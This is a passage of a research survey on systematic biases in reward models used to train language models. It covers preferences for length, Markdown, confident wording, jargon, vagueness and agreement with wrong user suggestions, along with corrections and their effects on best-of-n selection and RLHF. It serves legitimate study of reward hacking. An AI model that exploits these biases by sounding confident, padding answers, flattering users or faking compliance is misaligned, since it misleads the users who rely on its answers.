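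These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how large. Matched pairs differ only in format, so even a tiny score bonus can decide almost every comparison. FsfairX preferred the bold version 95.5% of the time, but adding Markdown to RM-Bench's detailed wrong chat answers lowered its accuracy only to about chance. To predict how often a format will make a wrong answer win, researchers have to compare its bonus with the usual score gap between right and wrong answers.

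More recent measurements use ordinary answers rather than matched pairs. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) had reward models score five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The table shows how often the top-scoring answer had more of a feature than the lowest-scoring one, excluding ties. Overlap is the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt.

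| Reward model | Length | Paragraph breaks | Overlap | Exclamation marks | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 54.9% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 67.6% | 65.3% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 63.2% | 57.4% | 54.6% | 52.0% | 67.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 50.8% | 55.4% | 56.0% | 65.0% | 66.8% |

The largest model is almost neutral on length but chooses the answer with more bold text two thirds of the time, so a reward model can be nearly free of one association and still have another. Paragraph breaks and overlap are more weakly associated with the choices of all three models. Shinoda and colleagues didn't measure lists and leave them for future work.

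Such figures do not estimate how much a feature itself affects a reward model's choice. For example, FsfairX chose the answer with more exclamation marks 52.0% of the time, close to chance, but in matched pairs it preferred the version with exclamation marks only 28.5% of the time. Length explains part of the difference, since longer answers have more room for exclamation marks. When Shinoda and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, the 52.0% fell to 47.6%.

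### Correct answers that lose because they are long

*One Bias After Another* tests length on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Mathematics suits this test because a solution can be made much longer without changing the result. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. They had the same model rewrite the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with more explanation and the same result. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the rewritten ones 477, and the incorrect ones 184.

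Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with each of the two correct versions. If length made no difference, accuracy would be the same for both. The last column uses the normal-distribution formula from earlier sections to estimate how much verbosity changes the score, in standard deviations of the gap between the answers.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Effect of verbosity |
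|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.99 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −0.22 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.36 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.48 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.73 |

The 2023 DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they are similar in length. Its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution is more verbose therefore reflects a preference for length, and its accuracy would presumably fall well below 50% if the incorrect solution were the verbose one.

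The four newer models penalize verbosity. The AllenAI model ranks the correct solution above the incorrect one for 81.2% of the problems when the correct solution is concise, but for only 56.2% when it is verbose. So for at least a quarter of the problems, lengthening the correct solution moved it from above the shorter incorrect one to below it. None of the four models falls below 50%, because their preference for correct solutions still outweighs the penalty.

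The rewrites may exaggerate the effect. The researchers checked the results of the concise solutions but don't report checking the verbose ones. A small language model could introduce mistakes while tripling a solution's length. Many readers would also dislike a padded 477-word answer to a simple problem, though they would presumably still prefer it to a wrong one.

Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the scores of the same four models rise with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, so a correlation would have given the opposite impression. Either longer answers in that benchmark tend to be better in ways that raise their scores, or the models respond differently to length outside mathematics.

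Evidence from Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B supports the second explanation. This model belongs to the same series as three of the models that penalize verbosity, and is between two of them in size. On Arena-StyleConflict, where users voted for the shorter of two chat answers, it gave that answer the higher score only 22.9% of the time. A series of reward models may therefore favour long answers in one domain and penalize them in another, possibly because extra length often adds information to a chat answer but was mostly padding in these mathematics solutions.

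### When a correction overshoots

The developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* suggests that this curation overcorrected and caused the opposite bias. Overcorrection is easier to see when researchers correct a finished reward model, because they can test the same model before and after.

The next table shows results for several corrections on RM-Bench, averaged over its four domains. In Hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The last column uses the Easy and Hard results to estimate how strongly the reward model prefers elaborate answers, with negative values indicating a preference for plain ones. Shinoda and colleagues tested the length corrections, and Sun and colleagues tested the Markdown corrections.

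| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Pull of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 0.34 |
| Length trend removed | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | −0.30 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B, uncorrected | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 0.61 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 0.48 |
| Length trend removed | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 0.04 |
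| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, uncorrected | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 0.64 |
| Markdown features switched off | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% | 0.41 |
| Average Markdown difference subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% | −0.85 |

Removing the length trend means estimating the typical score at each length and subtracting it. For the GRM model, this makes the three accuracies nearly equal, as they would be for a model with no style bias. The same method overcorrects FsfairX, which is now 20 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer is the plainer one.

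In the last and most extreme correction, Sun and colleagues measured the average change that Markdown makes to the model's internal state and subtracted it at each layer they edited. This gave the highest Hard accuracy in the table, 81.5%, but Easy accuracy fell to 20.8%. The correction therefore created a new set of items on which the model scores far below chance, those where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy also fell to 54.0%, close to guessing, because the subtraction removed much of what the model used to judge content.

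On the Hard comparisons alone, this would look like the best correction. A benchmark whose reference answers are always the plainer ones can't distinguish a model that ignores style from one that penalizes it, so a correction also needs testing on comparisons where the reference answer is the more elaborate one.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define overcorrection as a correction that makes the policy model's answers worse without another superficial feature replacing the corrected one. They prove that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish overcorrection from a successful correction, because the policy model may write answers unlike those in the test set.

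### Do length and formatting explain the low scores?

The Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons in RM-Bench differ only in how they pair styles, so style causes the low scores rather than just correlating with them.

Markdown accounts for part of the effect. Sun and colleagues switched off the ten internal features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown in six reward models. Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on average, while Normal accuracy changed by only about one point. By the estimate in the table, this reduced the influence of style by about a third on average (range 24% to 44%). The model that started lowest, a reward model from the Tulu 3 project, rose from 33.9% to 44.2% on the Hard comparisons, which is still below chance.

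Length, along with whatever varies with it, accounts for more of the pull than Markdown does. Removing the length trend eliminated nearly all of the pull in the GRM model and reversed it in FsfairX. This can't be explained by the correction favouring short answers that happened to be right, because RM-Bench has a short and a long version of every right and wrong answer. Normal accuracy barely changed, so the models still recognized correct answers about as well. The shares for length and Markdown can't be added together, because only the longer answers in RM-Bench have Markdown.

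It is less clear whether reward models respond to length itself or to the extra detail in longer answers. RM-Bench's concise answers are summaries, so they are both shorter and less detailed, and correcting for length removes the effects of both. Reber and colleagues held content as constant as they could and found much smaller effects of length than simple averages suggest, including for FsfairX. They conclude that much of the apparent length bias may be an artefact of how people measure it. The results for padded mathematics solutions are consistent with this, since the newer models did not score solutions higher for words that added nothing. If detail is the main cause, a reward model may be right to favour the longer answer in many ordinary comparisons, and its mistake is to give added detail more weight than a factual error.

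The results on Arena-StyleConflict are harder to interpret. Liu, Miao and colleagues edited five reward models to weaken their response to up to four features each, from a list that included length, verbosity, formatting and emojis. Average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. RM-Mistral-7B improved from 20.3% to 56.1%, while Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B reached only 39.7%, still below chance.

The list of features also included confidence, hedging and sycophancy, so these gains are not due to length and formatting alone. The reference answer in the test is always the shorter one, so a model that had learned to penalize length would also improve. Liu, Miao and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting how much each edit could lower accuracy on ordinary preference data. The remaining errors could come from bias that the edits missed or from mistaken votes in the answer key.

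LLMBar's distractors differ from the reference answers in several ways at once, so the evidence shows only that length and formatting accompany the low scores. Separating the causes would require rewriting the answers to match on individual features, for example by shortening each distractor to the length of its reference answer, and then scoring the pairs again.

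## Fluency, confidence, flattery and surface compliance

Besides being longer, LLMBar's distractors often sound more expert, more certain or more obliging than the reference answers. A program can't add or remove these qualities the way it deletes Markdown, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite the answer. They also need people to judge whether the rewritten answer is worse, because readers sometimes want technical terms or reassurance.

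### Five features compared with human votes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran the broadest test of this kind. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, following the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues. This gave 100 pairs of rewrites for each feature. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored both rewrites in a pair, and people chose between them.

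| Feature | What the rewrite adds | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Lists and similar organization | 89.5% | About as often |
| Vagueness | Many general claims in place of a few specific ones | About 61% | Much less often |
| Length | More words, nothing else | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | Technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | Agreement with the user's view | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

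Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers themselves judged the pairs for vagueness, because the questions concerned research on language processing. They knew what the experiment was testing, so the vagueness result is less independent than the others.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models went against the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, but for structure the rate was only 12.6%. Reward models strongly prefer lists, but people do too on these questions, so the preference rarely leads to disagreement.

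For jargon the rate was above 50%, although the reward models chose the jargon version only 47.5% of the time. People disliked jargon, while the reward models were more indifferent to it than attracted to it. The percentages imply that where people preferred the plain version, the reward models chose the jargon version in roughly 48% to 60% of pairs, about as often as they would have by guessing.

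Vagueness also had a disagreement rate above 50%, and here the reward models did favour the altered version. In one example, people preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the reward models preferred one that covered many broad topics but explained little. The vague answer was also formatted as a list of eight labelled topics, so some of its advantage may have come from its structure.

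All four reward models learned from the same 80,000 preference pairs, which Skywork collected from several public datasets, so their results are not independent. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of these pairs. When only one of the two answers was a list, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. In Bradley-Terry terms, these rates correspond to bonuses of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon.

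People therefore favoured jargon slightly in the training data but rejected it about four times out of five in the experiment. Ordinary answers with technical terms may come from better-informed writers, whereas GPT-4o added the terms to answers that didn't need them. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people also notice a feature more easily when nothing else differs. A reward model that learned a small bonus for jargon from ordinary answers would be likely to apply it to empty jargon too.

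### Retraining on counterexamples

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the worse one. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these counterexamples per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

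| Feature | Preference for the altered answer | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The models chose answers with each feature less often, as expected, because the feature always counted against an answer in the counterexamples. Their agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and flattery, the models had no excess preference to remove, and their disagreement with people rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error.

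For length, disagreement with the human majority fell by only 3.4 points after retraining. It would have fallen by 15.2 points if every changed verdict had moved towards the majority. Assuming that verdicts changed only from the longer answer to the shorter one, about 9 points of the change brought the models into agreement with people and about 6 took them out of it. The intervals are wide because they treat the results before and after retraining as separate samples. A paired analysis of the same 100 items would probably narrow them.

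Average RewardBench scores barely changed, so the retraining did no obvious general harm. But RewardBench has few items that would reveal a new bias against necessary technical terms.

### Fluency and polish

A controlled test of fluency would pair a clumsy correct answer with a fluent wrong one, then swap their fluency without changing the facts. No published study appears to have done this for reward models. Most of the evidence comes from language-model judges and from test items, such as LLMBar's, where the more fluent answer also differs in topic and length.

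Results for judges suggest that their susceptibility to polished writing varies between models and that training can reduce it. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a judge on 268,000 ordinary preferences. Its accuracy on LLMBar's Neighbor subset, whose distractors come from better writers, rose from 32.1% to 64.2%. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 79.1% on the same subset and GPT-3.5 scored 20.1%. The subset can't show how much of the improvement concerns fluency in particular.

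The evidence on fluency in reward models is fragmentary. In the experiment by Reber and colleagues, correcting the typos in a film review raised its score by two points. *RewardExplainer* lists a "polished prestige style" among the features that raise the scores of RM-Mistral-7B. Its example changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". Both results are shifts in scores, and neither shows how often a fluent wrong answer would score higher than a clumsy correct one.

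Extra wording doesn't always raise an answer's score. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model based on Qwen3-32B scored answers to a question asking for the capital of Italy. "Rome" got the highest score, while "It is Rome" and a version that added the city's nickname scored lower. This is a single prompt, but it fits the earlier finding that some newer reward models penalize padding in mathematics.

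### Correct answers that lose because they are hedged

Confidence is easier to isolate, because a writer can add doubt to an answer without changing what it claims. *One Bias After Another* compares "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Its multiple-choice questions come from GSM8K (mathematics), MMLU (academic subjects), PlausibleQA (questions with wrong answers chosen to be believable) and BigBench (mixed tasks).

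They argue that a reward model should prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged correct one, a hedged correct answer to any wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one. The newer models nearly always preferred the direct version of an answer they could identify as correct, but they also preferred the direct version when the answer was wrong.

The next table averages the results over the four sets of questions. The last column uses the normal-distribution formula from earlier sections to estimate how far hedging lowers the correct answer's advantage, in standard deviations of the score gap.

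| Reward model | Direct right answer beats direct wrong one | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong one | Effect of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 33.6% | −0.24 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 5.3% | −0.80 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 12.5% | −0.63 |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 26.3% | −0.61 |
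| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 5.4% | −0.71 |

Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points (range 9.4 to 30.6). In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the hedged correct answer won less than half the time. Each of these 15 results is about five standard errors or more below 50%, so hedging is one of the clearest known ways to push a reward model below chance.

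The direct wrong answer beat the hedged wrong one in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time. Readers might disagree about which of the two should score higher, since an unhelpful answer is still unhelpful when it admits doubt. Choosing a wrong answer over a correct one that opens with an apology is harder to defend.

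The newer models may partly be penalizing the hedge as padding, since it adds a clause that tells the reader nothing about the subject. Testing the answer with an equally long neutral opening would separate this effect from a penalty for expressing uncertainty. The experiment also used only one hedging phrase, so it doesn't show how reward models respond to a specific and useful caveat.

There are signs that reward models respond differently to different expressions of uncertainty. *RewardExplainer* found that RM-Mistral-7B tended to favour answers that pointed out missing information or a false premise. It also found that a precise confidence figure, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence", could raise that model's score even when the answer gave no basis for the figure. A reward model might therefore penalize an answer that honestly expresses doubt in words but reward one that includes a made-up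 confidence figure, though no one has tested both on the same model.

In a second experiment, *One Bias After Another* attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to correct answers. A well-calibrated reward model would favour "high" on the questions it could answer and "low" on those it couldn't. The rank correlation between the favoured label and the model's own success was highest for Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.35, and was 0.001 for DeBERTa. The label a reward model favours is therefore a weak predictor of whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

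### Flattery and agreement

Researchers use "sycophancy" for both a flattering tone and agreement with a user who is wrong. Reward models score the two quite differently.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, GPT-4o rewrote responses to validate the user's opinion and echo the user's language, and was instructed not to overdo it. The four reward models chose these flattering versions slightly less often than people did. The language-model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose them about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, so they matched how often people chose flattery overall better than they matched people's choices on particular pairs.

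To test factual agreement, *One Bias After Another* added a suggested answer to the user's message. The researchers kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so that following a wrong suggestion would be a clear error.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
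| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The AllenAI model is the clearest case of misdirection. It almost never rejects a correct suggestion, but it also switches to the user's wrong answer on more than half of the questions it had answered correctly.

DeBERTa's rate for wrong suggestions is similar, but luck probably explains part of its apparent agreement with users. Its accuracy should have stayed at 100% when the user suggested the answer it had already chosen, but it fell to 60.2%. A weak reward model gets many questions right by luck, and testing it only on those questions makes it look more knowledgeable than it is. Any change to the prompt then makes some of the lucky answers wrong. The same effect may explain part of the rate for the smallest Skywork model.

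The two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters still follow a wrong suggestion in 23.7% and 30.8% of cases. They share a training recipe but have different base models, and their rates are much closer to each other than to the AllenAI model's higher rate. The AllenAI model has the same Llama base as one of the Skywork models, so its higher rate more likely comes from training data or method than from the base model.

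### The writing style of particular language models

Preference data contain answers from a limited number of language models, and a reward model can learn to recognize how the successful ones write. To measure this, *One Bias After Another* calculates how predictable an answer y is to a given language model m:

s_m(y) = log P_m(y) / (length of y in bytes)

Some answers are predictable to every language model because they are ordinary. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the median s of the other models in a panel of ten from model m's s. The difference is high when an answer is more typical of model m than of the others. They then correlated this difference with reward scores for 4,800 answers to real users' prompts.

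The average absolute rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of scores. These associations don't show that a wrong answer in a familiar style beat a right one, and some styles may score well because better models use them.

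Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, deal with that last possibility by comparing reward scores with human votes. Chatbot Arena's ratings predict how often people would prefer one language model's answers to another's. The researchers measured the difference between this expected rate, P, and the rate implied by a reward model's scores, P̂:

mismatch = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

If people would choose a language model's answers 40% of the time and the reward model's scores imply 70%, the mismatch is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. In comparisons between Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini, four of five reward models overrated the Gemma model, with mismatches between 0.51 and 0.64. The fifth had a mismatch of 0.16.

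Zhu and colleagues chose this pair because it had the largest mismatch, so it shows the extreme of the error rather than its usual size. Across all the language models they tested, average reward scores rose with Arena ratings. Developers had tuned all the overrated models on preferences, which may have taught these models to produce features that reward models score highly. The comparison also assumes that Arena ratings apply to a different set of 805 prompts.

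### Answers that only look compliant

An answer can appear to follow an instruction without doing what the user asked. It may answer a similar question, respond to a text the user forgot to include, or follow a request inside the text it was supposed to summarize.

Park and colleagues collected 80 items of this kind in 2024. They ran several language-model judges on existing benchmarks, studied the errors, guessed what had caused them and wrote further examples to test each guess. Six types of error remained after this testing. The table shows how many items of each type four public reward models got right. The last column shows FsfairX again, after the team merged it with a version trained partly on their own counterexamples.

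| The distractor … | Items | Eurus | RM-Mistral | Starling | FsfairX | FsfairX, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is much longer | 17 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| cites figures, sources or technical terms | 14 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 14 | 13 |
| invents the content of a missing text | 13 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| continues the supplied text | 12 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| obeys an instruction inside the supplied text | 12 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
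| states a familiar fact instead of the one requested | 12 | 4 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

Only one result, Starling's 2 out of 17 on length, is clearly below chance, and it remains significant after correcting for all 30 results in the table. Eurus got 4 out of 12 right on familiar facts, but random guessing would do at least that badly about 19% of the time. Park and colleagues report percentages on twice as many items because they showed each pair in both orders, but order doesn't affect a scalar reward model's scores.

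The reward models did better than most of the judges. When the wrong answer made up a text that was missing from the prompt, Mixtral as a judge got 3.8% of items right and GPT-4o only 50%. Park and colleagues suggest that reward models benefit from training that directly compares good answers with bad ones. The choice of items may also have favored the reward models, because the items came from judges' errors and these reward models weren't used to select them.

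Inventing a missing text is tested by only 13 items and deserves more. Suppose a user writes "Summarize the article below" and forgets to paste the article. The right response is to ask for it, but that looks like a failure to comply, while a made-up summary looks like compliance. The correction, which doubled FsfairX's score on length, had no effect here. The correction's training pairs contained off-topic answers and deliberate errors, mostly from GPT-4, and Park and colleagues had not managed to get GPT-4 to write distractors of a specified type.

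Newer tests give mixed results on whether reward models reject answers to a related question instead of the one asked. *HARVE* (2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which tests reward models on answers that exploit their weaknesses, and found that eight open models of different sizes and families were still vulnerable. *RewardExplainer* ran the benchmark on three reward models, and each scored lowest on off-topic answers, one of the benchmark's five categories. FsfairX scored 53.5% in that category, RM-Mistral-7B 47.4% and Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B 69.0%.

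The focus domain of RewardBench 2 tests the same failure. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that the larger Skywork models score 96.4% (based on Qwen3-8B) and 98.4% (based on Llama 3.1 8B) on it. So whether off-topic answers mislead a reward model depends heavily on how the benchmark builders wrote those answers.

Instructions that a program can check are still harder. In the precise instruction following domain, where chance is 25%, the same two models scored 49.1% and 66.2%, and Skywork's earlier Llama-based model scored 42.5%. The 66.2% may be inflated by about 8 points, because the second model tends to agree with answer keys that Land and Bikel flagged as suspect, and they flagged 21% of the items in this domain.

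This domain tests whether a reward model detects that an answer broke a rule. It doesn't test the opposite failure, in which an answer follows the rule but defeats its purpose, such as a summary of exactly 50 words that leaves out the main finding. A suitable test would pair that summary with a 53-word one that includes the finding, and people would judge which one the user would prefer. No reward model benchmark appears to contain more than a few such pairs. The closest are LLMBar's GPTOut items, such as an answer that offers "Nickname" as a nickname. The two AlpacaFarm reward models scored close to chance on these items.

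### Features that no one listed in advance

Researchers already suspected all the features described so far, whereas *RewardExplainer* finds candidates by starting from the scores. A language model reads two answers that a reward model has scored and proposes behaviours that might explain the difference in score. A second language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers use the results to train the first model to make better proposals.

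After training, 38% to 48% of the proposals passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explaining model. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter would pass, so a single success is weak evidence. The tests also count any change in the score, however small.

To look for misleading features, the researchers took 50 pairs that RM-Mistral-7B had scored and kept the successful proposals from pairs where the model disagreed with the human preference. A language model then merged these into six:

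- padding that repeats the same content
- polished, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details back
- mentioning uses or topics beyond the request
- more decisive wording, such as "should" in place of "can"
- precise figures for uncertainty

Two of these, repeating the user's details and broadening the topic, are not among those Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. But 50 pairs is a small sample, and in some of them the human preference may have been wrong. All of these are better treated as hypotheses to test with matched rewrites of more answers.

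A feature can also raise a score for good reasons. One example asks why cattle can fly. The original answer says that cattle have wings or the ability to fly, then says they can't naturally fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. The proposed feature was answering directly before giving context, but the edit also supplied a clear correct answer, so the gain can't be attributed to directness alone.

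*BiasScope* (2026) applied a similar search to language-model judges and found 48 biases in one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Adding these biases to the answers in JudgeBench raised that judge's error rate from 48.6% to 53.1%. The judge was already close to guessing, so this result is better evidence of how many biases are possible than of how strong they are.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 copies of a small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, on overlapping parts of a preference dataset. Each preference pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and left out for the other five. A pair's memorization score measures how much the models had to memorize it. The score is the average probability that the 20 models assigned to the recorded preference, minus the average for the other five. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the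 score is 0.6.

The 0.3 in that example is below 0.5, so models that haven't seen the pair tend to get it wrong. Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 properties of each answer to see which were associated with such pairs. On unseen pairs, the models relied on length, complexity and compliance. They had to memorize the exceptions, where people had preferred a refusal or a brief reply, sometimes a single word.

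Memorizing exceptions makes a reward model look better on its training data than it is. It can score the short correct answers in that data properly and still score new ones too low, because it memorized individual cases and kept its general tendency. Its reliance on surface compliance may also explain why it can score a made-up summary above a request for the missing text.

In PRISM, one of the two datasets, the strongest predictor of success on unseen pairs was which language model wrote the answer. The reward models did badly when people had rejected an answer from a usually popular language model, so recognizing a style led to wrong choices there. Flattery and similar behaviour mattered little overall. Verhoeven and colleagues didn't edit the answers, so these results are associations. A smaller run with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

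### Which features mislead most reliably

Reward models can prefer a confident tone to a correct answer. All five models that *One Bias After Another* tested preferred a correct answer less often once it was hedged, and most of the resulting accuracies were well below chance. The effect was at most 0.8 standard deviations of the score gap, far smaller than the 2.75 estimated for added detail on RM-Bench's chat items. It could still push accuracy below chance because the correct answer's advantage was small to begin with.

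Agreement with a mistaken user comes next. Every model showed it, at rates from 24% to 63%, though the highest rate partly reflects lucky guesses. Vagueness and jargon follow, because reward models chose them against people's preferences about half the time. That evidence comes from one study and one set of training data.

Surface compliance is hard to treat as a single feature. Two older reward models scored close to chance on off-topic answers in RewardHackBench, while newer ones reject nearly all the off-topic answers in RewardBench 2. There are too few items on invented content to conclude much. The style of particular language models affects the scores of every reward model tested, but usually only slightly, and which styles score higher depends on the reward model.

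A flattering tone ranks last because reward models favored it no more than people did. Fluency can't be ranked until someone varies it separately from correctness.

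## What systematic errors do in use, and what removes them

Developers use reward scores to choose between a policy model's answers, so the direction of a reward model's errors can matter more than their number. Suppose a policy model gets half of its answers right and writes two independent answers to each prompt. Both answers are right for a quarter of prompts and both are wrong for another quarter, and there the reward model's choice makes no difference. It matters only for the remaining half, which have one answer of each kind. If the right answer outranks the wrong one 30% of the time, the share of prompts for which the user gets a right answer is

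25% + 50% × 30% = 40%

Picking at random would give 50%, so the user would be better off without this reward model.

More generally, let p be the share of the policy model's answers that are correct, and a the probability that a correct answer outranks a wrong one. Taking the higher-scoring of two answers changes the share of correct answers by p(1 − p)(2a − 1). The change is negative whenever a is below 50%, and largest when p is 50%. With p at 90%, the same reward model would lower the share by 3.6 percentage points instead of 10.

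The damage grows with the number of candidates. The table assumes that half of all answers are right, that the candidates are independent, and that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread but different averages.

| Candidates | Right outranks wrong 30% of the time | 50% (pure noise) | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 32% | 50% | 68% |
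| 16 | 21% | 50% | 79% |
| 64 | 14% | 50% | 86% |

Extra candidates make the result worse when the reward model tends to prefer worse answers, but are merely wasted when its scores are pure noise. The exact figures depend on how the highest scores are distributed. With the heavier-tailed Gumbel distribution, which leads to the Bradley-Terry model, the first column would be 31% for 16 candidates and would never fall below 30%.

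Misdirection also changes features of the answers unrelated to correctness, such as length. If half of the answers a model generates are long and the reward model always scores long answers higher, the user gets a long answer 75% of the time with two candidates and 94% of the time with four.

Training can raise the share of wrong answers more than selection can. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best possible policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If every wrong answer scores one point higher than every right one and β is 0.5, the odds of a wrong answer grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that started with 50% right answers would then give 12%.

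A reward model with a Hard accuracy of 30% on RM-Bench can have a higher a in use, because a policy model's wrong answers may be no more elaborate than its right ones. A preference for elaborate style then adds random error to the choice without favoring wrong answers. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM averages 61.3% over all nine style pairings in chat, so if all nine were equally common, choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates would raise the share of right answers from 50% to about 56%, while also making the answers more elaborate. Selection makes answers less correct only on prompts where the misleading feature is correlated with errors strongly enough to outweigh the reward model's preference for quality.

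### What happened to trained policy models

Liu, Yao and colleagues looked for such effects in four policy models from the Tulu 2.5 project. All four were trained with the same algorithm and settings, each on one of the four reward models that differ only in their preference data. They measured how much each policy model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automated chatbot test, fell when corrected for length and Markdown. Scores fell less for policy models whose reward models had higher Hard accuracy in chat, which suggests that a reward model's style bias carries over to the policy model. But with only four models, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24.

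The RM-Bench paper also compared reward models' accuracy on the benchmark with the policy models' results on mathematics, code and safety tests. The correlation was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07. Those figures are consistent with 12 data points, one for each combination of reward model and domain. Even if the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.85. The original RewardBench had a correlation of 0.21 with the same results, but with so few points the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that code answers tend to share one style.

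Larger studies have examined ordinary accuracy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt, and the models' average results on seven tasks correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. In training runs with 17 reward models, however, those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark produced policy models of similar quality. Some higher-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different base model than the policy model or had learned from a different set of prompts. Benchmark accuracy therefore predicts well how a reward model will do at choosing among answers, but only roughly how it will do in training.

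### Unwanted traits that arrive with quality

A policy model can also acquire an unwanted trait from a reward model that has no preference for it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy model based on Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't.

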